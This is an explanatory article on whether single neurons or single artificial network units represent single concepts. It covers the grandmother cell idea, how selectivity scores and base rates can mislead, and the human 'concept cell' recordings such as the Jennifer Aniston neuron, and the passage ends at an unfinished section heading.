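# Does a single unit detect a single concept? Evidence from brains and artificial neural networks

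## What the claim says and how selectivity is measured

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple units that pass signals to one another. Neuroscientists since the 1960s, and more recently researchers who study artificial networks, have asked whether a single unit can stand for a single concept, such as a particular person or a kind of animal. Researchers continue to report such units. The best-known report describes a cell in a patient's brain that fired in response to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. How much each report shows depends on what the researchers measured and what they meant by "detect", and both have varied considerably.

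A unit is one element whose activity researchers can measure. In a brain, it is a nerve cell, or neuron, and its activity is usually the rate at which it fires electrical pulses. In an artificial network, it is a number computed for each input, typically a weighted sum of other such numbers put through a simple function. Many image networks apply the same computation at every position in the picture, and all the results together, called a channel, count as a single unit. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use the word for any single number that depends on the input. This includes a direction (a weighted combination of the units in a layer) and a feature of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that represents a layer's activity with a few active features out of many.

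In a weak sense, a unit detects cats if it is more active, on average, when a cat is present. Almost any unit meets this standard for some concept, if only by chance, when researchers test enough concepts. In the strong sense, the unit responds whenever a cat is present, in whatever form, and is inactive otherwise, and the rest of the system depends on its response.

### The grandmother cell

The strong meaning is nicknamed the "grandmother cell", a term that comes from a joke. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces it to a course that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin taught at MIT around 1969. Lettvin told his students a story about a neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, who found some 18,000 neurons that responded only to a mother, whether alive or stuffed, upside down or in caricature. He removed all such neurons from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero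 of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still knew what a mother was but could not remember his own. Akakhievitch then went on to study grandmother cells.

Unknown to Lettvin, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed the idea seriously in a 1967 book. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more complex patterns, and that their responses depend less on the pattern's exact position on the retina. Konorski supposed that this progression continues up to "gnostic" units for faces, hands, places and the like. He expected these units to cluster in fields, so that damage to one field would abolish recognition of a whole category.

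Horace Barlow gave single cells a more general role. Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, a paper of 1972, set out five "dogmas". According to one of them, perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each tied to a pattern of events about as complex as what a word symbolises. Another holds that the faster such a neuron fires, the more certain it is that its pattern is present. Barlow was no believer in the grandmother cell, though. As Gross recounts, he thought a single cell too poor to carry a whole percept and proposed a handful of "cardinal" cells instead. (William James had imagined one "pontifical" cell at the top, and there are more cardinals than popes.)

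The term "grandmother cell" has never had a fixed meaning. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, points out that writers used it both for a cell for *my* grandmother and for a cell for *a* grandmother, and never specified whether the cell should also respond to her voice or the smell of her house. Roy (2013), who defends grandmother cells in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, includes cells for entire categories such as animals or houses. Under the strict definition, which is the most informative, a grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to one concept and nothing else. This definition allows many cells for the same concept. Lettvin's story about a surgeon involved 18,000 such cells, and Gross notes that with such redundancy the loss of a cell or two might not matter. Finding many cells for one person is therefore compatible with the hypothesis,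 but finding that one of those cells also responds to an unrelated concept is evidence against it.

### Local, sparse and distributed codes

The question behind the joke is whether the code is local or distributed. In a local code, each thing has its own unit, perhaps with spare copies. In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

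Whether a code is local depends on what it is taken to represent. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, a 2010 reply to the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's defence of grandmother cells, Plaut and McClelland illustrate this with a model of reading that has one layer of units for letters and another for words. The word "time" activates four units in the letter layer. That layer is local relative to letters but distributed relative to words, because "time" needs four units and each of those units also helps represent other words.

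In the same model, the unit for "blur" responds strongly to "blur" and also partly to "blue". Bowers would say that the unit *responds* to two words but *codes for* one. Plaut and McClelland answer that this changes the claim from one about the unit's activity to one about its knowledge, meaning what the connections into and out of it store. If they are right, a recording of a selective response cannot by itself show that the code is local, and it cannot easily rule out a local code either.

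According to *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, *n* units that are either on or off can represent *n* concepts with a local code and 2^*n* with a distributed code. For ten units, that is 10 concepts compared with 1,024. However, an observer can learn little from a single unit in a distributed code.

In a sparse code, which lies between the extremes, each thing activates a small fraction of the units. Sparseness can also mean the fraction of things that activate a given unit, and for on/off units the two fractions have the same average. Suppose each thing activates 20 of 1,000 units. There are more than 10^41 ways to choose the 20, so capacity is not a problem. The average unit responds to 2% of things, or 200 out of 10,000 familiar things. But in an experiment with 100 pictures, it would respond to only about two, and so would look very much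 like a cell devoted to one or two concepts.

Plaut and McClelland distinguish how many things a unit responds to from how unrelated those things are. Even in a very sparse code, a unit may respond to a few unrelated things. In artificial networks, researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Barwich treats sparse coding as a different theory from the grandmother cell, because sparse coding can arise from learned associations and does not need a hierarchy of increasingly complex features.

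### Four questions

A claim that a unit detects a concept runs together the answers to four questions:

- Does the unit respond when the concept is present?
- Is the concept present when the unit responds?
- What else would the unit respond to, among things nobody has tried?
- Does the brain or network use the response?

An example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why a label should be checked both for whether the unit responds to every instance of the concept and for whether it responds to anything else. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit responds to the two dogs and the cat. If the unit is labelled "dog", it responds to every dog, but one of its three responses is to the cat. If it is labelled "animal", all its responses are to animals, but it misses three of the six. Only the label "pet" passes both checks, because the two dogs and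 the cat are the only pets in the set.

The two measures also give different results for real neurons. *Grandmother cells* (Thomas and French, 2016) re-examines recordings from 219 neurons in the temporal cortex of a monkey that had learned to tell pictures of trees from other pictures. Of these neurons, 57 fired only to trees or only to non-trees. When a tree cell fired, a tree was on the screen, but none of the 57 responded to every example of its preferred category. They would therefore pass a test based only on what they fire to, but fail one that checks whether they fire whenever the category is present.

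Thomas and French care most about whether the brain uses a cell's signal. In their analogy, a machine serves pie, salad, noodles or steak, and an extra output lights a lamp whose colour always matches the dish on its way. Cutting the lamp's wire doesn't change the food. They are willing to believe that grandmother cells exist, but suspect that they are like the lamp, accurate indicators that the brain doesn't use. Their evidence is that a computer program could tell from the recordings, 83% of the time, whether the monkey had seen a tree, and did not do significantly worse without the category-selective cells. It did much worse without 49 broadly tuned cells that responded somewhat more to one category. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the researchers removed the cells only from an analysis, and the monkey's brain may use them in a way the program did not.

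As Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) write in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, "Use implies causality." A correlation between a unit's activity and behaviour does not establish that the unit causes the behaviour, because the stimulus may drive each separately. Better evidence comes from changing the unit's activity while keeping the stimulus the same. Researchers can do this by stimulating or silencing a neuron, or by ablating a unit in an artificial network, which means switching it off and seeing what the network then does worse.

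Plaut and McClelland observe that nobody can establish that a neuron responds to "one thing" without testing it on all possible things, which no experiment can do. If a unit stays silent to 100 things picked at random, the data are still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with it responding to as many as 3% of all things, or 300 out of 10,000. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, objects that critics misstate the theory, which concerns only familiar items; "no one ever claimed" that there were neurons for unfamiliar words or novel faces. This is fair, and it reduces the number of things to test, but an adult is still familiar with far more things than any recording session can cover.

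A unit's measured selectivity also depends on which concepts are on the list. Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) searched TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, for units that track single diagnostic codes in hospital records. Their selectivity score runs from 0 to 1 and roughly measures how much of a unit's total association with the codes comes from a single code. The highest score was 0.73, and they concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. They also warn that the score tends to rise as the list gets shorter, because it doesn't include a unit's associations with concepts off the list.

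A unit can also appear to detect a concept when it is responding to something correlated with that concept. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for neurons that represent the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green apples tend not to be. A neuron that responds to redness will look like a ripeness neuron unless the test includes a variety that can be green and ripe. Pohl and colleagues also distinguish invariance, which here means responding to a concept in whatever form it appears. Testing whether a unit responds when the concept is present covers invariance too, provided the test includes all the forms. For example, a unit that fires to every photograph of a cat may not respond to the word "cat".

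### The scores, worked through on one unit

Most published claims rest on a score, and the common scores measure different things, so they can rate the same unit differently. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show the concept, and a made-up unit's activity passes a chosen threshold for 9 of those 10 and for 50 of the others. That gives 9 hits, 1 miss, 50 false alarms and 940 correct rejections. Suppose also that the unit's mean activity is 9 over the images with the concept and 1 over the rest.

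| Score | Formula | The made-up unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate (recall, sensitivity) | hits / (hits + misses) | 9/10 = 90% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) | 50/990 ≈ 5% |
| Specificity | 1 − false-alarm rate | about 95% |
| Informedness | hit rate + specificity − 1 | about 0.85 |
| Area under the ROC curve | chance that a random image with the concept outscores a random image without it, ties counting half | about 0.92 |
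| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 9/59 ≈ 15% |
| Precision among the 60 strongest images | concept images among the 60 / 60 | at most 10/60 ≈ 17% |
| CCMAS | (a − b)/(a + b), with a and b the mean activity inside and outside the class | (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8 |
| Intersection over union | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 9/60 = 0.15 |

When this unit fires, the concept is absent five times out of six, yet its hit rate, informedness and CCMAS are each high enough to make it look like an excellent detector.

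Informedness is 0 for a unit that fires without regard to the concept and 1 for a perfect one. It depends on the threshold, so Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, take the threshold at which it is highest. The ROC curve avoids the choice. Lower the threshold step by step, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each step, and measure the area under the line: 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. (The value of 0.92 in the table treats the unit as simply on or off.)

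The precision among the strongest images measures only the top of a unit's range of responses. According to Gale and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues in 2015 asked raters what the 60 images that most excited a unit had in common, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of them shared a label. No unit could pass this test in the toy set, because only 10 images show the concept. If the set were a hundred times larger, with the same proportions, the unit would fire to 900 images with the concept and 5,000 without. Its 60 strongest images might then all show the concept, a perfect score, even though its overall precision would still be 15%. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which the language model GPT-5.4 judges whether a single visual feature explains the 20 strongest images for a neuron. Even if one does, the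 result doesn't show how many other images with the feature fail to excite the neuron, or what excites it at half strength.

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), which Morcos and colleagues used in 2018 according to Gale and colleagues, has the opposite fault. It uses every image but reduces them to two averages, one for the class and one for all other images. If the toy unit's nine hits each have an activity of 10, its fifty false alarms each have an activity of 19.8, and every other image has zero, the means are still 9 and 1 and CCMAS is still 0.8, even though every false alarm is about twice as strong as every hit. The many silent images outside the class lower the average there, which hides the fifty strong false alarms.

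Intersection over union is stricter because misses and false alarms both enlarge the denominator. In image networks, researchers usually compute it over pixels. In Network Dissection, they take the region where a channel is active and the region people have marked as, say, "lamp", and divide the overlap by the total area the two regions cover. A channel counts as a detector if this value is above 0.04, which is a low threshold.

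Under a strict definition, a unit is fully local for a class if every image in the class excites it more than any image outside the class. Gale and colleagues use a graded version, the hit rate at perfect precision, which is the share of a class's images that outscore everything outside the class. The toy unit with the strong false alarms has a hit rate of zero on this measure. They found that selectivity scores conflict on real units in image classifiers much as they do here.

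Papers also use the same names for different measures. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, rather than the activity as a prediction of the label, so their "recall" is precision in the table above and their "precision" is the hit rate. Pohl and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the fraction of the uncertainty about the concept that the response removes, and "specificity" for the fraction of the variation in the response that the concept explains. For the toy unit, these are about 0.41 and 0.10, compared with 90% and 95% under the usual definitions.

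### The base rate

What drags the toy unit's precision down is mostly the rarity of the concept. Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the share of test examples that contain the concept. Then

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The toy unit's precision depends on how common the concept is in the images. Precision is about 95% if half the images show the concept, 66% if one in ten do, 15% if one in a hundred do, and under 2% if one in a thousand do. The hit rate, false-alarm rate and informedness stay the same throughout. An experimenter who shows equal numbers of cats and non-cats can therefore truthfully report that the unit is nearly always right when it responds, even though its responses would nearly always be wrong on a set of pictures in which cats are rare. At a base rate of 1%, the unit's false-alarm rate would have to fall from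 5% to below 1% for most of its responses to be right.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this problem. They took units with known or well-fitting labels, then either deleted a random half of the labels or added random wrong ones until there were twice as many. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five reliably did: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, intersection over union and F1 (a combination of precision and hit rate). Most of the failures involved rare concepts. When wrong labels were added, all but one of the scores fell for units active on more than a tenth of the inputs, but many hardly changed for rarely active units.

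The enlarged toy set shows why. If half of its 1,000 concept images lose their labels, the hit rate stays at 90%, but 450 former hits become false alarms among the 99,500 images that now count as lacking the concept. Informedness drops only from 0.849 to 0.845, while precision falls by half, from 15% to under 8%. Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as a minimum, and a score that passes them still covers only the images in the test set. A reader who has the hit rate, the precision and the base rate can work out the false-alarm rate, but published claims often supply just one of the three.

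## The Jennifer Aniston neuron and other concept cells

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues described a cell that fired to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own. None of the other 80 pictures in the set produced a significant response, so its hit rate and precision were both 100% for that set. The cell was in the hippocampus, part of the medial temporal lobe, a region that also includes the amygdala and is essential for memory of facts and events. Neuroscientists now use the term "concept cell" for a neuron in this region that responds to different pictures of one person, place or thing, and sometimes to its name.

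### The 2005 experiment

The eight patients had epilepsy that drugs did not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes for seven to ten days to find where the seizures began, and fine wires at the electrode tips picked up the firing of nearby neurons. In earlier recordings, the researchers had come across a unit that responded only to three very different pictures of Bill Clinton, and others that responded to the Beatles, *The Simpsons* or Michael Jordan. They then looked for such units systematically.

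In a screening session, a patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of which the team had chosen after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, in random order. The team then picked out every picture that had produced a response in at least one unit. In a testing session soon afterwards, they showed three to eight views of each person or thing in those pictures, including the original picture and others with different clothes, poses or angles. A typical testing session had 89 pictures of 14 people or things, and the published counts come from 21 testing sessions.

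Separate screening and testing sessions reduce the risk of mistaking chance responses for real ones. With 47 units and 94 pictures, a screening session yields about 4,400 combinations of unit and picture, and a few will look like strong responses by luck. The same chance response is unlikely to occur twice, so a response that returns in the testing session is probably real. The new views help show whether a unit responds to the person or only to some detail of one photograph. This check was incomplete because one of the views that counted as a hit could be the original picture.

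The team counted a response if the unit's median number of spikes (electrical pulses) over the six showings was at least two and exceeded the unit's average baseline by more than five standard deviations. Without the two-spike minimum, a median of one spike would have counted as a response in a quiet cell like the Aniston cell, which averaged 0.02 spikes at baseline and had a five-standard-deviation threshold of only 0.82 spikes. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. On average, these units responded to 2.8% of the pictures.

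The team then tested whether a unit responded to a person or just to one picture. They computed the area under the ROC curve for that person's pictures and for 99 random groups of the same number of pictures. They counted a unit as invariant only if the person's pictures gave a larger area than all 99 random groups. Suppose a unit fires to just one of seven pictures of Aniston and to none of the other 80 pictures. About 8% of random groups of seven will include that picture and so match the real area. At least one of the 99 groups will almost certainly do so, and the unit will fail. To pass reliably, a unit has to respond to several pictures of the same person.

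Fifty-one units passed, while chance alone would produce one or two passes in 132 such tests. Of the 51, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods. Their areas ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. A unit that is silent to everything else would have an area of 0.76 if it fired to only about half of the person's pictures. Random groups are also easy to beat because they mix people with buildings and animals, so a unit that fired to several similar-looking actresses could pass as a unit for one of them.

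The Aniston cell's perfect score depends on how the researchers defined the concept. The cell did not respond to photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. The researchers classed these as pictures of something else, so they counted the lack of response as correct. Had they classed them as pictures of Aniston, each would have been a miss. They made a similar decision for a patient who mistook the Bahá'í Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and scored the two buildings as one landmark. That is sensible if the unit tracks what the patient believes, but it means that the label depended on the patient as well as the pictures.

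The most striking case of invariance was a cell in another patient that responded to the actress Halle Berry. It fired in response to photographs and a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, but not to pictures of someone else in the Catwoman costume. A written name looks nothing like a face, so shared visual features cannot explain this pattern. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both pictures of a person or thing and the written name, although the team showed names in 18 of the 21 sessions.

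Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons for not claiming that there is one cell per concept. Eight of the 51 units responded to more than one person or thing. The sessions were short and covered a tiny part of what a patient could recognise. Finally, if a cell fired to only one of the thousands of things a patient knows, a set of about 90 pictures would usually not include that thing. The team found effective pictures so quickly that each cell probably responds to more than one kind of thing, and researchers have since used this reasoning to estimate how many.

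### Several cells in one signal

A wire in the brain picks up spikes from several neurons. Researchers separate them by spike sorting, in which software detects each spike and groups spikes of similar shape, on the assumption that one neuron's spikes look alike at a given wire. A group counts as a single unit if its spikes have a consistent shape, stand out from the noise and almost never follow one another within three milliseconds, since a neuron takes a moment to recover after each spike. A group that mixes spikes from several neurons the software cannot tell apart is a multi-unit. In the 2005 experiment, researchers classified the units by eye, and nearly two thirds were multi-units.

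| Units in the 2005 experiment | Total | Single units | Multi-units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded | 993 | 343 | 650 (65%) |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 | 64 | 68 (52%) |
| Passed the invariance test | 51 | 30 | 21 (41%) |
| Passed and responded to two people or things | 8 | 2 | 6 (75%) |

Merging the spikes of different neurons makes the neurons look less selective than they are. In *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, the supplement to the 2005 paper, Quian Quiroga describes a wire that picked up spikes from two cells. One was the Aniston cell, and the other responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant and, less selectively, to some other pictures. If the software had grouped their spikes together, the researchers would have seen one multi-unit that responded to both Aniston and Bryant. Another wire picked up separate responses to Halle Berry and Mother Teresa.

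Each of the six multi-units that responded to two things may therefore have been two cells with one concept each. The two single units are harder to explain this way. The supplement describes a single unit that responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the temple that the patient mistook for it, and to Aniston with Pitt. Unless the sorting failed to separate two neurons with similar spikes, this cell was not a grandmother cell in the strict sense.

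The group had found few such cells in its earlier studies, partly because it detected spikes differently. In those studies, the researchers set the threshold for detecting spikes at the start of the experiment, when very selective cells were silent, so they usually missed these cells.

### Names and new pictures

The group added spoken names in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), from which Roy quotes two cases. A cell in the hippocampus responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A cell in the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to nothing else in the set.

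*Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) estimates how often a cell responds when its concept appears, which individual cases do not show. For each person or thing, the researchers presented three pictures, the written name and the spoken name 30 times each. Of 450 units, 35 responded. A unit that responded to one picture of a person had a 78% chance of responding to another, or 75% when the researchers left out the pictures from the screening session. A typical hit rate for new pictures is therefore about three quarters, well below the Aniston cell's 100%.

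Names were less effective. Among the 47 pairs of a unit and a person or thing it responded to, the written name produced a response in 38% and the spoken name in 45%. Only 28% of the pairs combined invariance across pictures with responses to both forms of the name.

Rey and colleagues also tested whether the coding is graded. Cells in the visual cortex that supplies the medial temporal lobe typically respond more strongly to some views of an object than to others, so the strength of the response carries information about the view. In the medial temporal lobe itself, when two pictures of one person both produced a response, the responses differed significantly in strength only 20% of the time. Most cells there were either close to their maximum or close to silent. Responses to names differed from responses to pictures more often, especially in timing.

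### Responses to associated people

Seven of the 35 units in that experiment responded to more than one person or thing, even though each session included only three to five people or things. Those that activated the same unit often had a recognizable connection. The 2005 supplement reports a second Aniston cell that also responded to a similar-looking co-star from the television series *Friends*. The cell may have responded to both actresses because they look alike or because they appeared in the same series.

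*Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* (Rey, De Falco and colleagues, 2018) reports that 37 of 81 responsive units responded to more than one picture, mostly pictures associated with each other. One unit responded to a Boeing airliner, the inside of an aircraft cabin and Leslie Nielsen, who acted in the film *Airplane!* To check whether these units were really several neurons recorded as one, the researchers compared the shapes of the spikes that different pictures produced. The shapes differed significantly in only 5 of 208 pairs of responses. This makes merging less likely but doesn't rule it out, because spike-sorting software merges neurons when their spikes look alike.

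Such a unit usually responded equally strongly to both items in a pair, so its firing does not reveal which one the patient is looking at. The group has estimated that a cell that responds to one person, such as Bill Clinton, has about a 4% chance of responding to a closely associated person, such as Hillary Clinton, and less than a 1% chance of responding to an unrelated one. In an earlier experiment that the 2018 paper describes, patients learned to pair two items, and cells that had responded to one item began to respond, more weakly, to the other.

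These responses are hard to label. The review *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a cell that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T, to his written name and to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone. The label "Mr. T" leaves out Lundgren, and "actors in *Rocky*" wrongly includes Stallone, since all three acted in the *Rocky* films. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute the pattern to associations the patient had learned, though other researchers argue that visual similarity explains some responses of this kind.

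### Changes of context

In rats and monkeys, cells in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings or the task changes. A human cell that seems to respond to a person might likewise do so only in certain situations. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with stories. In each session they chose two people or two places, usually ones that had activated different neurons, and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls and spots Jackie Chan. The patients learned the four stories and then retold them.

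Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other while the patients were learning the stories. The responses of 32 of these 33 units (97%) did not differ significantly between the two stories in which the person or place appeared. A program using the activity of all the units identified the person or place correctly 84% of the time, but the story only 46% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

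Both stories showed the same photograph of the person, which makes similar responses more likely. However, the team also recorded 22 of the 33 units while patients retold the stories without seeing that photograph, and none of those units distinguished between the stories. The small number of units is a more serious limitation, because one exception in 33 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of exceptions as high as nearly 16%.

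A larger experiment found a share within that range. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons while patients compared two pictures to answer a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?". Which picture was shown affected 597 neurons. The question had no significant overall effect on 524 of these, but it did affect the other 73, or 12%. One cell, for example, responded to a hamburger, but more strongly when the patient had to decide which item they had last seen in real life. Another 127 neurons distinguished between the questions but not between the pictures, and only 50 responded to particular combinations of picture and question. So most cells that respond to a particular picture keep doing so when the context changes, and mostly other cells represent the context.

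A 2023 experiment appears at first to contradict this. In *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, Donoghue, Cao and colleagues had five patients do two tasks. The patients first watched a stream of pictures, looking for immediate repeats, and then steered through a virtual beach to four treasure chests, one after another. Some cells that had responded to pictures in the first task responded in the second to a chest's place in the sequence. In the version with objects, 17 of 69 cells did this, significantly more than expected by chance. In the version with faces, 18 of 102 did, about as many as expected by chance.

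These cells, though, responded to pictures in general, not to one person or thing. Of the 51 cells selective for one face, 9 also responded to the place in the sequence, as did 13 of the 83 cells selective for one kind of object. About 8 and 11 would be expected if the two properties were unrelated. The experiment is therefore no evidence that concept cells tend to switch roles, but it does suggest that a cell selective for one face can still respond to something quite different in another task. Even this is uncertain, because the criterion for face-selective cells was lenient. Of 608 neurons, 51 met it, and up to 30 could have done so by chance.

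### The 2026 sleep study

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, November 2026) reported on 1,415 units, including 659 multi-units, in 17 patients. After a screening session with 100 to 150 pictures, the researchers chose up to 12 that had made at least one neuron respond and built a story from them. They presented only these pictures and, in most cases, the written names in shorter sessions before and after the patients learned the story, and again the next morning. At least one picture drew a response from 339 units. The researchers removed 25 that responded to more than one, which left 314 "selective" units. They called the 86 of these that also responded to the matching name concept cells.

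"Exactly one picture" here means one of the pictures in the patient's story, which had 6 to 12 pictures (median nine). For a story with nine pictures, even if the other eight were a random sample of all things, a unit that responded to none of them could still, at 95% confidence, respond to as many as 31% of all things. A test this small can show that a unit does not respond to pictures in general, but not that it responds to only one thing.

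The scoring also made second responses harder to detect. For each picture, Niediek and colleagues took the unit's average spike count, subtracted the mean count for the other pictures and divided by the standard deviation of those other counts. Even a consistent response had to score at least 1 to count. Suppose a unit fires ten spikes to one of nine pictures, four to another and none to the rest. For the picture with four spikes, the other eight counts have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the score is (4 − 1.25)/3.5, or about 0.8, and the unit would count as responding only to the first picture. A cell like the one that fired strongly to Oprah Winfrey and weakly to Whoopi Goldberg could easily be counted as responding to only one person, so more units than the 25 removed probably had a second response.

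The study mainly examined what these cells do after learning. The patients learned the story in the evening, retold it, slept and retold it in the morning. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the five seconds before the picture of their concept appeared, so recalling the concept was enough to activate them. During slow-wave sleep, a deep stage that many researchers link to memory storage, pairs of concept cells in the hippocampus tended to fire together. The average correlation between their spike counts was 0.039, compared with 0.018 for pairs of neurons that had responded to none of the story's pictures. During ripples, which are brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity, the figures were 0.182 and 0.040. These comparisons included at most 14 pairs of concept cells. The cells' firing order did not follow the order of the story.

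Niediek and colleagues interpret the joint firing as a trace of the learned story. As evidence, they report that among the larger group of selective units in the hippocampus, pairs that fired together more during recall also did so during later slow-wave sleep, with a significant correlation of 0.20. The correlation between joint firing during recall and before the patients had seen the story was about as large, at 0.22, but it was not significant and came from about half as many pairs. Some of the joint firing during sleep may therefore have existed before the patients learned the story. The researchers also recorded from the cells without stimulating or silencing them, so the results do not show whether remembering the story depends on those cells.

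## How many concepts does a concept cell respond to?

In 1987, the psychologist Irving Biederman estimated that a typical adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 different objects. A screening session includes about 100. Suppose 88 pictures are picked at random from the things a patient knows, and a cell responds to only one. At 95% confidence, the cell could still respond to as many as 5% of the things the patient knows, or 1,000 out of 20,000. More views of the same person don't narrow this range, because they don't test whether the cell responds to anyone else.

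Researchers would hardly ever see a true grandmother cell respond. If its one concept is among 20,000, a random set of 88 pictures has a 0.44% chance of including it. In a session with 42 such cells, each with its own concept, there is about a one in six chance that any would respond. In real sessions of about this size, about eight units responded. Quian Quiroga and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2005 when they declined to call their cells grandmother cells. The reasoning is not decisive, because the team chose many pictures of people and places that the patients knew well, and the brain may devote more cells to those.

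### The 2006 estimate

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues sought to estimate sparseness, *a*, the fraction of all stimuli to which a neuron responds. For a grandmother cell, *a* is 1/*U*, where *U* is the number of things the patient has stored. In a fully distributed code, *a* is about 1/2.

They first treated every response as all or nothing. A neuron with sparseness *a* that sees *S* unrelated pictures then responds to *s* of them with the binomial probability

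P(*s* | *a*) = C(*S*, *s*) × *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*),

where C(*S*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures out of *S*. Next they needed a prior, meaning a statement of how likely each value of *a* was before anyone saw the data. They used a uniform one, in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under that prior, every count from 0 to *S* has the same overall probability, 1/(*S* + 1). Bayes' rule divides the first probability by the second, which gives the probability density of *a* after the recording:

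f(*a* | *s*) = (*S* + 1) × C(*S*, *s*) × *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*).

This curve peaks at *s*/*S*, and its mean is (*s* + 1)/(*S* + 2). With 88 pictures, the mean is 1/90, or 1.1%, for a cell that never responds and 2.2% for a cell that responds once. So with a uniform prior, no single cell can yield a mean below 1.1%, however selective it is. Waydo and colleagues recognized that if two neurons both stay silent through the same 100 pictures, the true sparseness is probably well below what either curve suggests. They therefore computed one curve for each session, using the number of units that responded to any picture and the number of pictures that made at least one unit respond, and averaged the curves over sessions.

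The data came from 1,425 units in 34 sessions with 11 patients. With a response threshold of five standard deviations above baseline, as in the 2005 experiment, the averaged curve has a mean of 0.54% and a peak at 0.23%, and *a* lies below 1.4% with 95% probability. Lowering the threshold to three standard deviations raises the mean to 1.2%. The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion neurons, so a sparseness of 0.54% means that a typical picture activates about 5 million of them. It also means that each cell responds to some 50 to 150 concepts, if the total is taken to be Biederman's 10,000 to 30,000 objects.

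Such a cell would usually look much more selective than it is. Take one that responds to 0.54% of 20,000 things, or 108 of them, and show it 88 pictures:

- It responds to none with probability 0.9946^88, or about 0.62.
- It responds to exactly one with probability 88 × 0.0054 × 0.9946^87, or about 0.30.
- It responds to two or more with the remaining probability, about 0.08.

Among cells of this kind that respond at all, about 78% (0.30 out of 0.38) would appear to respond to a single concept. With 500 unrelated pictures, the figure would fall to about 19%. Some recent experiments use that many pictures, but the pictures are related. In *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, researchers recorded 1,237 neurons while patients saw 500 pictures from only 50 categories.

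The estimate depends on several assumptions besides all-or-nothing responses. Waydo and colleagues assumed that neurons respond independently, apart from any correlation the pictures cause, and they found no significant correlations to contradict this. They also assumed that all neurons share one sparseness, although they treated the width of the curve as a rough guide to how much sparseness really varies. Finally, they assumed that every recorded cell helps to represent objects. If some cells serve another function, the estimate is too low. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the mean to 0.9%.

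Two other biases, which the team thought more serious, make the estimate too high. Most neurons near an electrode never fire during a session. In one part of the hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons may lie within range of a four-wire electrode, yet researchers usually identify between one and five units per electrode. The team also favoured pictures of familiar people and places, which may activate more cells than less familiar ones. It therefore treated its figure as an upper bound. It also suggested that the cells might signal how recent or familiar a thing is, in which case a cell might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time.

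Waydo and colleagues also checked the model against the sessions. With a sparseness of 0.54%, an average session of 42 units and 88 pictures should have 15.9 responsive units and 17.9 effective pictures. The real averages were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. Only the picture count is close to the prediction, though the team considered the agreement very good. Half the expected number of units accounted for nearly the expected number of pictures, so each responsive unit must have responded to more pictures than the model predicts, which would happen if some cells respond far more readily than others.

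### Two populations of cells

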